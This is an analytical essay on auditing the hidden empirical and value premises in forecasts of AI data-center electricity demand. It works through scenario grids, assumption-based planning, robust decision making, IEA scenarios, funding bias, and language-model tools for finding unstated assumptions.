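Dewar, Builder and colleagues (1993), in *Assumption-Based Planning*, retell one of Schwartz's examples. Shell was considering a multibillion-dollar platform for the Troll gas field off Norway, which made sense only if gas prices stayed high. European countries had informally agreed to buy no more than 35% of their gas from the Soviet Union. Shell's planners wrote a scenario called the "Greening of Russia", in which the Soviet Union opened up to the West, the limit ended and cheap gas flowed into Europe. They named Mikhail Gorbachev as someone who might lead such a change. Because the story was plausible, Shell worked harder to cut the platform's cost and avoided paying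 high prices for oil fields. When oil prices fell, it could buy reserves at half the price of six months earlier. This is a former insider's success story, so it is weak evidence that the method works in general.

Scenario planners normally choose axes for things they cannot control, as Shell did with Soviet politics. Their own value judgments therefore never become an axis unless an auditor adds one.

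### A grid for Eastmark

Eastmark's scenario grid can have growth on one axis, from the flatter trend (2.5 GW of data-center load in 2032 and no shortage) to the steeper one (8 GW and a 5 GW shortage). The other axis is normative, and covers whether Eastmark must serve all requested load immediately or may make data centers wait or cut back at peak hours.

| | Fast growth (8 GW) | Slow growth (2.5 GW) |
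|---|---|---|
| **Eastmark must serve all requested load at once** | Start building 5 GW of plants now, and keep old plants open until the new ones are ready | Build nothing yet, but get permits and reserve turbines in case growth speeds up |
| **Data centers may have to wait or cut back** | Connect them on terms that let the grid operator cut them off at peak, and build only the plants that developers pay for | Build nothing, and process applications in the ordinary way |

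Only the top left cell supports the minister's 5 GW. Even there, Eastmark is late, because data-center load uses up all the spare supply when it passes 3 GW early in 2029, and a gas plant started in 2026 would open about a year after that. *Large-Scale Data Center Integration in Power Systems* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the same mismatch in real grids, where a large AI data center can arrive within 12 to 24 months but new plants and lines usually take three to seven years.

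The normative premise matters much more in the left column than in the right. If growth is slow, people who disagree about what Eastmark owes its data centers can still agree to build nothing for now.

Real projects resemble different cells. According to Xie and colleagues, the utility Entergy will serve a Meta campus in Louisiana with about 2.26 GW of new gas plants and up to 1.5 GW of solar, and Meta's contract covers the cost. In Abilene, Texas, the developer of an OpenAI campus is combining a grid connection with its own generation, including about 360 MW of gas turbines. Some grid operators offer connections that they can interrupt.

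Some measures make sense in every cell. Deposits, for example, help show which applicants are serious, whatever Eastmark owes them. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists recommends looking for such "least regrets" measures across many futures.

The two axes need different treatment, however. Planners can give each column a probability, but the row is for Eastmark's legislature to choose.

### Assumption-based planning

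RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when extending past trends no longer gave a believable picture of future threats. Dewar and colleagues start from an existing plan rather than a picture of the future, so their method suits audits. Its five steps are to find the plan's important assumptions, decide which are vulnerable, and then define signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions.

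In this method, an assumption is important if it is load-bearing, and vulnerable if some plausible event could break it within the period the plan covers. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows an assumption becoming more or less secure. Shaping actions try to control whether the assumption holds, and hedging actions prepare for its failure. Dewar's 2002 book, also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates the difference with a dinner date. Taking an unreliable car to the repair shop beforehand is a shaping action, and arranging to borrow a neighbor's car in case the first one breaks down is a hedging action.

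Here is how the method might apply to two premises behind Eastmark's 5 GW, one empirical and one normative:

| | Data centers will draw 8 GW in 2032 | Existing customers may fairly pay for a plant that nobody ends up needing |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is load-bearing | At 2.5 GW, Eastmark needs no new plants | If developers carried the risk, some would withdraw their requests |
| What could break it | Developers cancel, or chips become much more efficient | Regulators or voters reject it |
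| Signpost | Developers stop paying deposits | A regulator refuses to let a similar utility charge its customers |
| Shaping action | Offer faster connections to developers that sign long contracts | Limit how far household bills can rise |
| Hedging action | Build the plants in 1 GW stages | Write exit fees into the contracts |

A good signpost is unambiguous and hard to fake. Dewar and colleagues worry about military opponents who send false signals. A developer's press release can also mislead, so a paid deposit is better evidence.

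They also give a test for when to act. Planners can wait if a signpost will give them enough warning to respond, or if they could respond quickly once the assumption has failed. Otherwise they should consider acting now. Eastmark cannot wait for developers to break ground before starting a gas plant, because the data center would open before the plant did. But it can get permits now and delay most of the spending.

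The Army work supports looking for hidden premises. Dewar and colleagues found 23 assumptions in a draft concept for future warfare, 15 stated and 8 unstated. They published nine as examples and concluded that, of those nine, arguably only the unstated ones were important, though this is a small sample from one plan. They suggest finding such premises by looking for statements that express a real choice. "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" reveals little, because no army would plan to produce the worst. "We will stress offensive operations" rejects an alternative, so one can ask why. In Eastmark's plan, "we will keep power reliable" also reveals little, but "we will meet new load by building plants" expresses a choice.

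The method can still miss value judgments. Dewar and colleagues focused mainly on assumptions about things the Army could not control, but planners control which values they adopt. An auditor who copied that focus would leave out the second premise in the table. The signposts for that premise are also more limited as evidence, since a hostile vote shows that a normative premise has lost support but not that it was wrong.

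### Robust decision making

Robust decision making uses computers to test a plan against far more futures than anyone could write stories about. It is meant for what Lempert (2021) calls deep uncertainty, in which the people involved do not know, or do not agree on, how likely different futures are or what their actions will lead to. Planners usually predict the future, choose the best plan for it and then check how sensitive that plan is. Lempert reverses the order:

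1. Propose a plan.
2. Run it through many futures, without first deciding which is likeliest.
3. Find the conditions in which it fails.
4. Revise the plan and run it again.

Analysts may run the model thousands or millions of times, then use data-mining software to find what the failures have in common, according to *Technical Policy Briefing Notes*. According to the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit, one reason not to start with a prediction is that people often underestimate the uncertainty, and another is that rival predictions can produce gridlock. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) lists assumption-based planning among the method's ingredients.

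A small version for Eastmark uses 12 futures, in which data centers draw from 1 to 12 GW in 2032, in steps of 1 GW. Existing supply can cover the first 3 GW. Suppose a plan fails if it leaves more than 1 GW of new plants idle or more than 1 GW of requested load unserved. The first column of numbers shows how many futures each plan passes, and the other two show the number it passes when only one kind of error counts as failure.

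| Plan | Both errors count | Only unserved load counts | Only idle plants count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build 5 GW | 3 of 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Build 2 GW | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Build nothing | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Build 2 GW, and 3 GW more if deposits point to at least 7 GW of load | 6 | 9 | 9 |

The futures are the same in every column, but the ranking of the plans changes with the definition of failure. Planners who wanted 5 GW could make that plan look robust by not counting idle plants as a failure, and sceptics could make building nothing look robust by not counting unserved load. An auditor should therefore ask who defined failure, and rerun the test with a definition that the other side would accept.

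The staged plan is the best compromise, since people who weigh the two errors differently could all accept it. But it works only if the deposits arrive by about 2028, early enough to build the extra plants. Passing 9 of 12 futures also does not mean a 75% chance of success, because nobody has claimed that the futures are equally likely. As with the Yucca Mountain model, no number of runs will reveal a problem outside the range the analysts chose.

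### What the energy agency's cases vary

The best-known scenarios of AI's power use are the four cases in the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025):

| Case | What the agency assumed | Data-center use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Current regulation, and industry projections of server shipments | About 1,200 TWh |
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI, stronger supply chains, and more flexibility in where and how data centers run | More than 1,700 TWh |
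| High Efficiency | The same demand for AI as in Base, but more efficient software, hardware and buildings | About 970 TWh |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption of AI, less investment and tighter local limits | About 700 TWh |

The cases vary how much AI people use, how efficiently it runs and how quickly companies can build. These are all empirical assumptions, and together they change the result by a factor of about 2.4. The Rhodium Group, a research firm, likewise built its higher-demand scenario by raising the growth rate.

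None of the four IEA cases starts from a policy goal, such as limiting data centers' share of electricity or giving homes and factories priority. They treat governments as a source of faster or slower growth. In the IEA's follow-up report, *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the Lift-Off case assumes that policy progress shortens the wait for grid connections. Local opposition also counts as a constraint on building, though the people who object may be defending something they value. The agency reports that 20 US projects worth an estimated $98 billion were blocked or delayed in one quarter of 2025. The names "Lift-Off" and "Headwinds" suggest that everyone wants growth.

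This design suits the agency's purpose, which was to show the energy sector what it might have to supply, and the agency labels the cases as exploratory. The IEA also builds goal-based scenarios. Latitude Media reports that one edition of its yearly outlook put world electricity demand at mid-century at 50,000 TWh in the base scenario and 66,000 TWh, about a third more, in a scenario that limits global warming to 1.5 degrees.

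An auditor could add a similar case in which governments hold data centers to 1.5% of the world's electricity, roughly their share in 2024. In the Base Case, data centers use about 3% in 2030, or 950 TWh, so the limit would be about 475 TWh, slightly less than they used in 2025. AI could then expand only as fast as it became more efficient. Few governments may want such a limit, but the case would show how much computing it would prevent.

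The 2026 report keeps the same four cases and raises the Base Case for 2030 only slightly, from 945 to 950 TWh. Lift-Off now stays closer to Base in the near term because of shortages. Analysts estimate, for instance, that factories can make enough specialized memory for at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. High Efficiency and Headwinds diverge from Base later than before because investment is so strong. The agency also sees more room for growth to exceed its projections after 2030. These revisions all concern empirical assumptions.

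### When readers take a scenario for a forecast

The IEA gives its cases no probabilities, but readers often treat the Base Case as a forecast. The trade publication PV Tech, in *AI data centre demand to ‘more than double’ by 2030*, cited a share that "in its base rate scenario, the IEA forecasts". *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, a Brookings Institution briefing by Tanner, Belle and colleagues (2026), called the agency's projection of 130% growth in US demand "this forecast". Even a peer reviewer of the 2025 report wrote of revisions to "their forecasts" in the newsletter post *The IEA Weighs in*. In 2026 the agency invited this reading by calling the Base Case its "central projection" and a "balanced assessment". The confusion probably does little harm here, because the Base Case seems to be the agency's best guess for 2030.

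Quoting a scenario without its premise can do more harm when the scenario was built to answer a different question. In *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), the Columbia economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh studies who is paying for data centers and how their borrowing affects financial stability. Studying how a very large boom might be financed requires a scenario of one. In a working paper published that autumn, Van Nieuwerburgh used a US buildout of 188 GW by 2032, which would cost nearly $9 trillion, or an average of 3.2% of GDP a year from 2025. Soon people online were saying that data centers would require more than 3% of GDP.

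Greenstein (2026), also an economist, objected in *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast* that a forecast, unlike a scenario, has to allow for how prices, shortages and politics will affect what gets built. Officials use forecasts to decide on power lines, utility rates and tax breaks, so calling a scenario a forecast could cost the public money. The scenario's details are deep in the appendix of the paper that presents it, and an earlier draft of that paper had put the cost above $10 trillion. Greenstein thinks nearly 3% is unlikely but finds half of the 3.2% plausible.

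Greenstein is right about the label, but the evidence on the size of the boom is less clear. Spending $9 trillion on 188 GW would cost about $48 billion per gigawatt, within the IEA's range of $40 billion to $50 billion for the most advanced AI data centers, so the dispute is mainly about how many gigawatts companies will build. BloombergNEF, which does publish a forecast, expects 194 GW of US data-center demand, but not until 2035.

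According to the IEA, leading technology companies plan to invest $715 billion in 2026, a little over 2% of US GDP. If about three-quarters of that goes into American data centers, the country has already reached the 1.6% that Greenstein finds plausible, and spending would only have to keep pace with the economy to stay there. But spending may slow, because the IEA expects the 2026 investment to absorb almost all the cash that the largest companies generate. Further growth depends on lenders and investors, the subject of Van Nieuwerburgh's research.

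A scenario is harder to mistake for a forecast if its author publishes the cost per unit of capacity, so that readers can multiply it by the amount they expect to be built. By Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, every 10 GW costs about $480 billion, or 0.17% of GDP a year over the period.

### Whether scenarios improve judgment

Experiments give scenario planning some support. In experiments published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker found that people who worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is usually an improvement because most people's ranges are too narrow. In a 2013 experiment on management students, Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that scenario planning improved decisions and reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are described as gains or as losses. In a 2015 paper, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues reported that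 transportation experts who had judged an investment against several scenarios came to prefer more flexible options.

Wider ranges and more flexible plans would help with Eastmark's growth axis. These experiments did not test whether people noticed a value judgment they had taken for granted.

The evidence for assumption-based planning is thinner. Dewar and colleagues point out that watching one plan over time proves nothing unless a rival plan runs in parallel. They propose judging a method by whether planners find it useful, and count their own as a success. That is a weak test, since intelligence analysts also valued techniques that later failed to improve accuracy in experiments. Dewar does give an example of uncovering a hidden premise. In late 2000, a manufacturing company's plans seemed to assume that the economic boom would continue, and the head of planning was surprised to hear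 this. The market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn, so the example doesn't show whether the discovery would have helped.

A direct test of whether scenario grids help in audits would be fairly inexpensive. Researchers could give two groups the same forecast and recommendation, ask one group to build a scenario grid with a normative axis, and count how many people in each group notice that the recommendation depends on a value judgment.

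## Judging whether an audit is fair and useful

An audit is an argument too, and it can be as one-sided as the forecast under examination. Most readers cannot repeat the work, so they need a format in which bias is easy to spot. For each load-bearing premise, a finished audit should give the premise in a sentence that its holders would accept, its type, the place where it enters, how far the result moves without it, and the best case for it. Here are two entries, laid out vertically, for reports that pull in opposite directions:

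| | Department of Energy's 2025 grid report | London Economics' 2025 report on data-center forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | New data centers should get the power they ask for, even if old plants must stay open to supply it | Other customers should not have to pay for plants built for data centers that never open |
| Type | Normative, unstated | Normative, implied |
| Where it enters | Between the projected shortage and the call for intervention | In the summary, which counts what idle plants would cost other customers but not what a shortage would cost |
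| What changes without it | The 818 hours stay the same, but they no longer show that the government should stop closures | The finding that forecasts are too high stays the same, but it no longer shows that regulators should fear idle plants more than a shortage |
| Best case for it | A dismantled plant is hard to replace, and delaying data centers may cost the country more than keeping the plant | Those customers did not ask for the plants and gain little if the data centers never open |

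In both columns, the number still holds but the recommendation does not. This is common with normative premises, so an auditor should report the effect on the number and the recommendation separately. If nobody could rerun the model, the entry should read "not tested".

The auditor can check the wording of a premise by asking the forecasters whether they would accept it. They would probably reject "AI companies matter more than households", and rightly, because their argument needs a much weaker premise. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, found the same fault in an automatic system for writing out arguments premise by premise. It misstated premises in 44.2% of cases, sometimes by making them too broad, as when "this medicine reduces cold symptoms" becomes "all medicines reduce cold symptoms". It left out essential premises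 in 20% of cases and added unnecessary ones in 48.3%. Ryu and colleagues therefore judge a reconstruction on accuracy, completeness and parsimony, which are also suitable criteria for audits done by people.

### How audits go wrong

An auditor who examines only opponents' reports can get every entry right and still mislead, because readers will conclude that only one side has hidden premises. This mistake is easy to make because political camps read different research. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva et al., 2026) cites a study of US congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5% of the cited papers were cited by both sides. Readers should be suspicious if every audited report reaches a conclusion the auditor dislikes. Auditors can protect themselves by choosing reports with a rule they set in advance, such as taking the five forecasts that a regulator cited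 most often.

Another mistake is to call a disputed fact a value judgment. People disagree about whether data centers will cut their power use at peak hours, but contracts and meter readings will eventually show who is right. Labeling the dispute "normative" lets the auditor skip weighing the evidence and makes the dispute look permanent. An audit has made this mistake if it marks an entry normative when some future measurement would resolve it.

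Audits can also go on forever, because every premise rests on others. Ryu and colleagues turn inductive arguments into logically valid ones by adding the line "If these premises are true, then the conclusion is true." An auditor could ask what supports that line, then what supports the answer, and so on. Even without this regress, there are many premises to check. In 3,175 short arguments averaging about 270 words, Ryu and colleagues found about eight premises each, and 41% of the premises were implicit. At that rate, a 30,000-word report would have about 370 hidden premises.

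A workable rule is to stop questioning a premise once both sides accept it or once the recommendation would hold under the most plausible alternative. For example, the minister might cite the jobs that data centers bring to defend the premise that Eastmark ought to serve all load by building plants. The auditor should check how many jobs they bring, which is an empirical question, but need not ask why jobs matter, since the minister's critics also want people to have jobs. The two sides still disagree about how much higher household bills may go for each job. If further questions only restate that disagreement, the auditor should write it down and leave it to the legislature.

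Exposing a premise does not refute it. The Department of Energy's report never states its premise that data centers must be served. This is a fair criticism of the report, but it is not evidence that data centers should go without power. An audit makes a mistake if it concludes that a premise is wrong only because it was unstated. Writing the best case for each premise helps auditors avoid this.

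Auditors have hidden premises too. An auditor who shows that the case for keeping coal plants open rests on a value judgment, and concludes that the plants should close, has assumed that closing them is right unless someone proves otherwise. Any audit that ends in a recommendation should therefore include a table of its own premises, preferably checked by someone who disagrees with the recommendation. Olteanu and colleagues suggest that researchers also publish statements about the experiences and concerns behind their work. In their own statement, they mention unease about research motivated by "hypothetical, speculative settings", so readers who value such research know where to look for bias.

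### Doubt as a way to delay

People trying to spread doubt can ask the same questions as honest auditors. In December 1953 the heads of almost every major American cigarette maker met at a New York hotel to plan a response to the evidence that smoking was dangerous, according to Trinity College's *Fake News*. A 1969 document from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson described the strategy as "Doubt is our product" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*). Three years later an executive at the industry's lobbying group wrote of creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it" (Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Institute*).

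*The science of spin* defines manufactured doubt as the deliberate misrepresentation of knowable facts to promote an agenda. An auditor who points out a real gap is not manufacturing doubt, but outsiders can seldom see intentions until internal documents come out.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that calls for "evidence-based" AI policy can have the same effect as the tobacco campaign. If governments must have strong evidence of harm before they regulate, they may never adopt the rules that would produce the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who came to regard the demand for scientific proof as "always a formula for inaction and delay". They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern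 how developers work, for example by making them register large models or report accidents. They argue that scientific uncertainty may justify postponing a substantive rule but is a reason to adopt a process rule sooner.

Somebody could misuse an assumption audit in the same way, by finding one more hidden premise each time a decision approaches. But an audit requires people to state their premises, not prove them. For example, a government can write down in one sentence its judgment that missing one dangerous AI system would be worse than making a hundred safe developers fill in forms, and act on that judgment today, even though nobody can prove it.

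Advice to wait for stronger evidence also relies on a judgment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) repeats the International AI Safety Report's description of an "evidence dilemma", in which early measures may turn out to be unnecessary, while waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared. An auditor should write down which of these errors the advice implies is worse.

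Casper and colleagues' own argument depends on a premise of this kind. They call the risk of some companies doing needless paperwork "practically negligible" compared with the dangers of AI. To support their wider claim that their proposals are affordable, they note that leading developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome steps. That argument is stronger for large companies than for small ones. Critics can raise this objection only because Casper and colleagues state the premise openly.

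An audit that serves to delay a decision usually has no end date, doesn't specify what answer would satisfy the auditor, and tests the case for acting but not the case for waiting. In Eastmark, the auditor should finish before the utility has to order turbines. If some questions are still open by then, the auditor should explain the assumptions behind each choice.

### Who paid for the forecast

Casper and colleagues also criticize an article by 17 researchers calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy. Five of the researchers had ties to for-profit companies that the article did not list, and a later note acknowledged "unlisted affiliations" without naming them. Casper and colleagues rightly call this a red flag, since a policymaker who knew of these ties might have read the article more carefully. But the ties don't affect whether the article's reasoning is sound.

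Sceptical reports have sponsors too. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, paid for the 2025 Bipartisan Policy Center guide in which Koomey and colleagues question alarm about "explosive" electricity demand. Koomey discloses that a government laboratory, AMD, Amazon, Cadence Design Systems and Microsoft fund other projects of his. The Southern Environmental Law Center commissioned the London Economics report, as its title page and first paragraph show.

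Both reports question high forecasts, but their sponsors have different interests. An environmental group may welcome doubts about power demand because they weaken the case for new gas plants and pipelines. Nvidia may welcome them because they calm fears about AI's use of power, but it would lose if investors began to doubt the demand for its chips. So knowing who paid for the reports would not have been enough to predict their conclusions.

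An audit's funding, like a utility's profit motive, is a reason to check the work, because a sponsor can influence the choice of question, the range of cases or the emphasis of a summary even when every sentence is true. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader thinks a utility's forecast is as likely to be too high as not. An independent consultant would call it too high 90% of the time if it is and 20% of the time if it isn't, so that verdict raises the probability to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or 82%. A consultant who leans toward a client that wants low forecasts might give the same verdict 90% and 60% of the time, which raises the probability only to 60%. In this example, the sponsored verdict supports the same conclusion, but less strongly.

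Someone who can check the data directly doesn't need to estimate the consultant's bias. London Economics' evidence of duplicate requests held up, although its chip comparison did not. Rejecting the whole report because of its client would have meant discarding that evidence.

A record of deception justifies much stronger suspicion than funding alone. *Tobacco Company Efforts* cites a 2006 US court ruling that the major cigarette companies had formed a continuing illegal "enterprise". It also cites an international treaty that obliges governments to protect health policy from the industry's interests.

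Auditors should not assume that only companies have interests. Tran and colleagues examined 2,664 public comments on US AI policy and found that every kind of commenter often cited its own work. Businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length, although the researchers had reason to expect businesses to overwhelm regulators with technical material.

### Audits by language models

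Because audits are slow, researchers have begun to give parts of the work to language models. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes AuditForecast, a fixed procedure that makes a model show how it reached its own forecast. The model calculates a base probability, lists outside factors, and assigns each factor a multiplier for the odds. A base probability of 40% means odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. If one factor multiplies the odds by 1.5 and another by 0.8, the odds rise to 0.8, a probability of 44%. Anyone who disputes a multiplier can change it and recalculate.

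The procedure also improved accuracy. On questions from the prediction market Polymarket, its average squared error was 0.1225, against 0.1342 for the same model using ordinary web search. Cao and colleagues had a language model grade the factors behind some stock-price forecasts after the results were known. It judged that 73% pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, with overstatement more common than understatement. The forecasts missed about a quarter of the factors that were discoverable at the time. These were yes-or-no questions about near-term events, with no recommendations, so the procedure has no step for finding value judgments.

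*Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an assumption audit. Its system, ARGUS, reads studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing places with and without it, and checks whether the researchers supported 11 kinds of assumption. When Zhang and colleagues planted 11 flaws, one at a time, in an invented study, ARGUS found eight and a keyword search found two. On 26 real economics papers, ARGUS gave no judgment about 40% of the time because it had found no relevant passage.

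Two people also rated five of those papers. ARGUS was harsher than they were on 25 of the 33 assumptions it judged, and never milder. In most of these cases it had retrieved a loosely related passage, found no support there, and rated the assumption high-risk, as if exposing an assumption were the same as refuting it.

Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, tested whether models notice a hidden problem without prompting. They asked models for programs that predict, for example, how likely a child is to come to harm if social workers do not step in. Past records include families who received help, so a program that learns from them can underestimate that risk. Without a hint, none of the older models' child-welfare programs addressed this problem, and 23% of the newer models' did. When the prompt specified the target, the assumption and the procedure, 99% to 100%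 of programs addressed it across all settings.

The newer models mentioned the problem but did not fix it in the program in 57% of their unprompted child-welfare answers. An auditor should therefore give a model specific questions, and should not count mentioning a problem as testing for it. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment in which expert analysts followed their AI agent's randomly assigned preferences in 86% of choices such as what to measure. A model that drafts an audit could steer the auditor in the same way.

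Other systems look for unstated premises directly. Feng and Hunter (2026), in *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes*, use a model to propose the missing steps and a logic program to check whether the conclusion follows. In *AssumptionMiner* (2026), which covers programming tasks, one openly available model found 75% of the unstated assumptions, and 80% of its proposals were correct. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had generated the reference answers used for scoring. A tool for policy documents, described in *Discourse-Aware Policy Analysis with Argumentation* (2026), however, prompts its model to extract only arguments that are "EXPLICITLY stated", so it would miss the hidden premises that matter most here.

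None of these studies measured how well models find hidden value judgments in published forecasts. Researchers could test this by deleting a stated value premise from a report and checking whether a model, or a human auditor, can identify it. Until then, models are best used to suggest candidate premises for people to classify and test.

### Disclosure and independent review

Existing American rules on evidence do little to bring out normative premises. According to Tran and colleagues, a 2025 executive order, "Restoring Gold Standard Science", directs federal agencies to rely on reproducible and transparent science. But a researcher could reproduce the Department of Energy's figure of 818 hours exactly and still not learn whether data centers ought to be served. Olteanu and colleagues ask researchers to state their values, which they call "normative rigor", and doing so would bring out these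 premises.

Public comment gives critics a chance to be heard, which the clean-energy groups complained the department had denied them. But agencies often change nothing in response. Tran and colleagues cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

Casper and colleagues propose that independent outsiders assess advanced AI systems and report what access they had, what methods they used and what they found. Governments could adapt this to forecasts. If officials cite a forecast to justify a large expense, they could require its authors to publish the inputs and a table of premises, and have both reviewed by someone the authors did not choose. Reviewers would also need better data. Koomey and colleagues noted in 2025 that no public system tracked data-center projects nationally, which makes duplicate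 requests hard to detect.

An audit's fairness also depends on who reviews it. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) proposes a role for one of the largest AI research conferences, whose members have the technical knowledge. But Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organizations with the most papers there in 2023. A consensus of AI researchers also can't settle who should pay for an unused power plant, so a review of that premise should include electricity customers.

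Requiring disclosure could also produce empty statements such as "we value reliability". Casper and colleagues point out that lawyers advise companies not to write down dangers that a court might later use against them, and forecasters may be just as careful with their value judgments. Reviewers can ask what choice such a statement expresses, as Dewar and colleagues did with the Army's plans.

The rule should also cover forecasts that officials cite as a reason not to build. If Eastmark turns down the 5 GW because a consultant expects load of only 13 GW, the consultant should have to fill in the same table as the planners.
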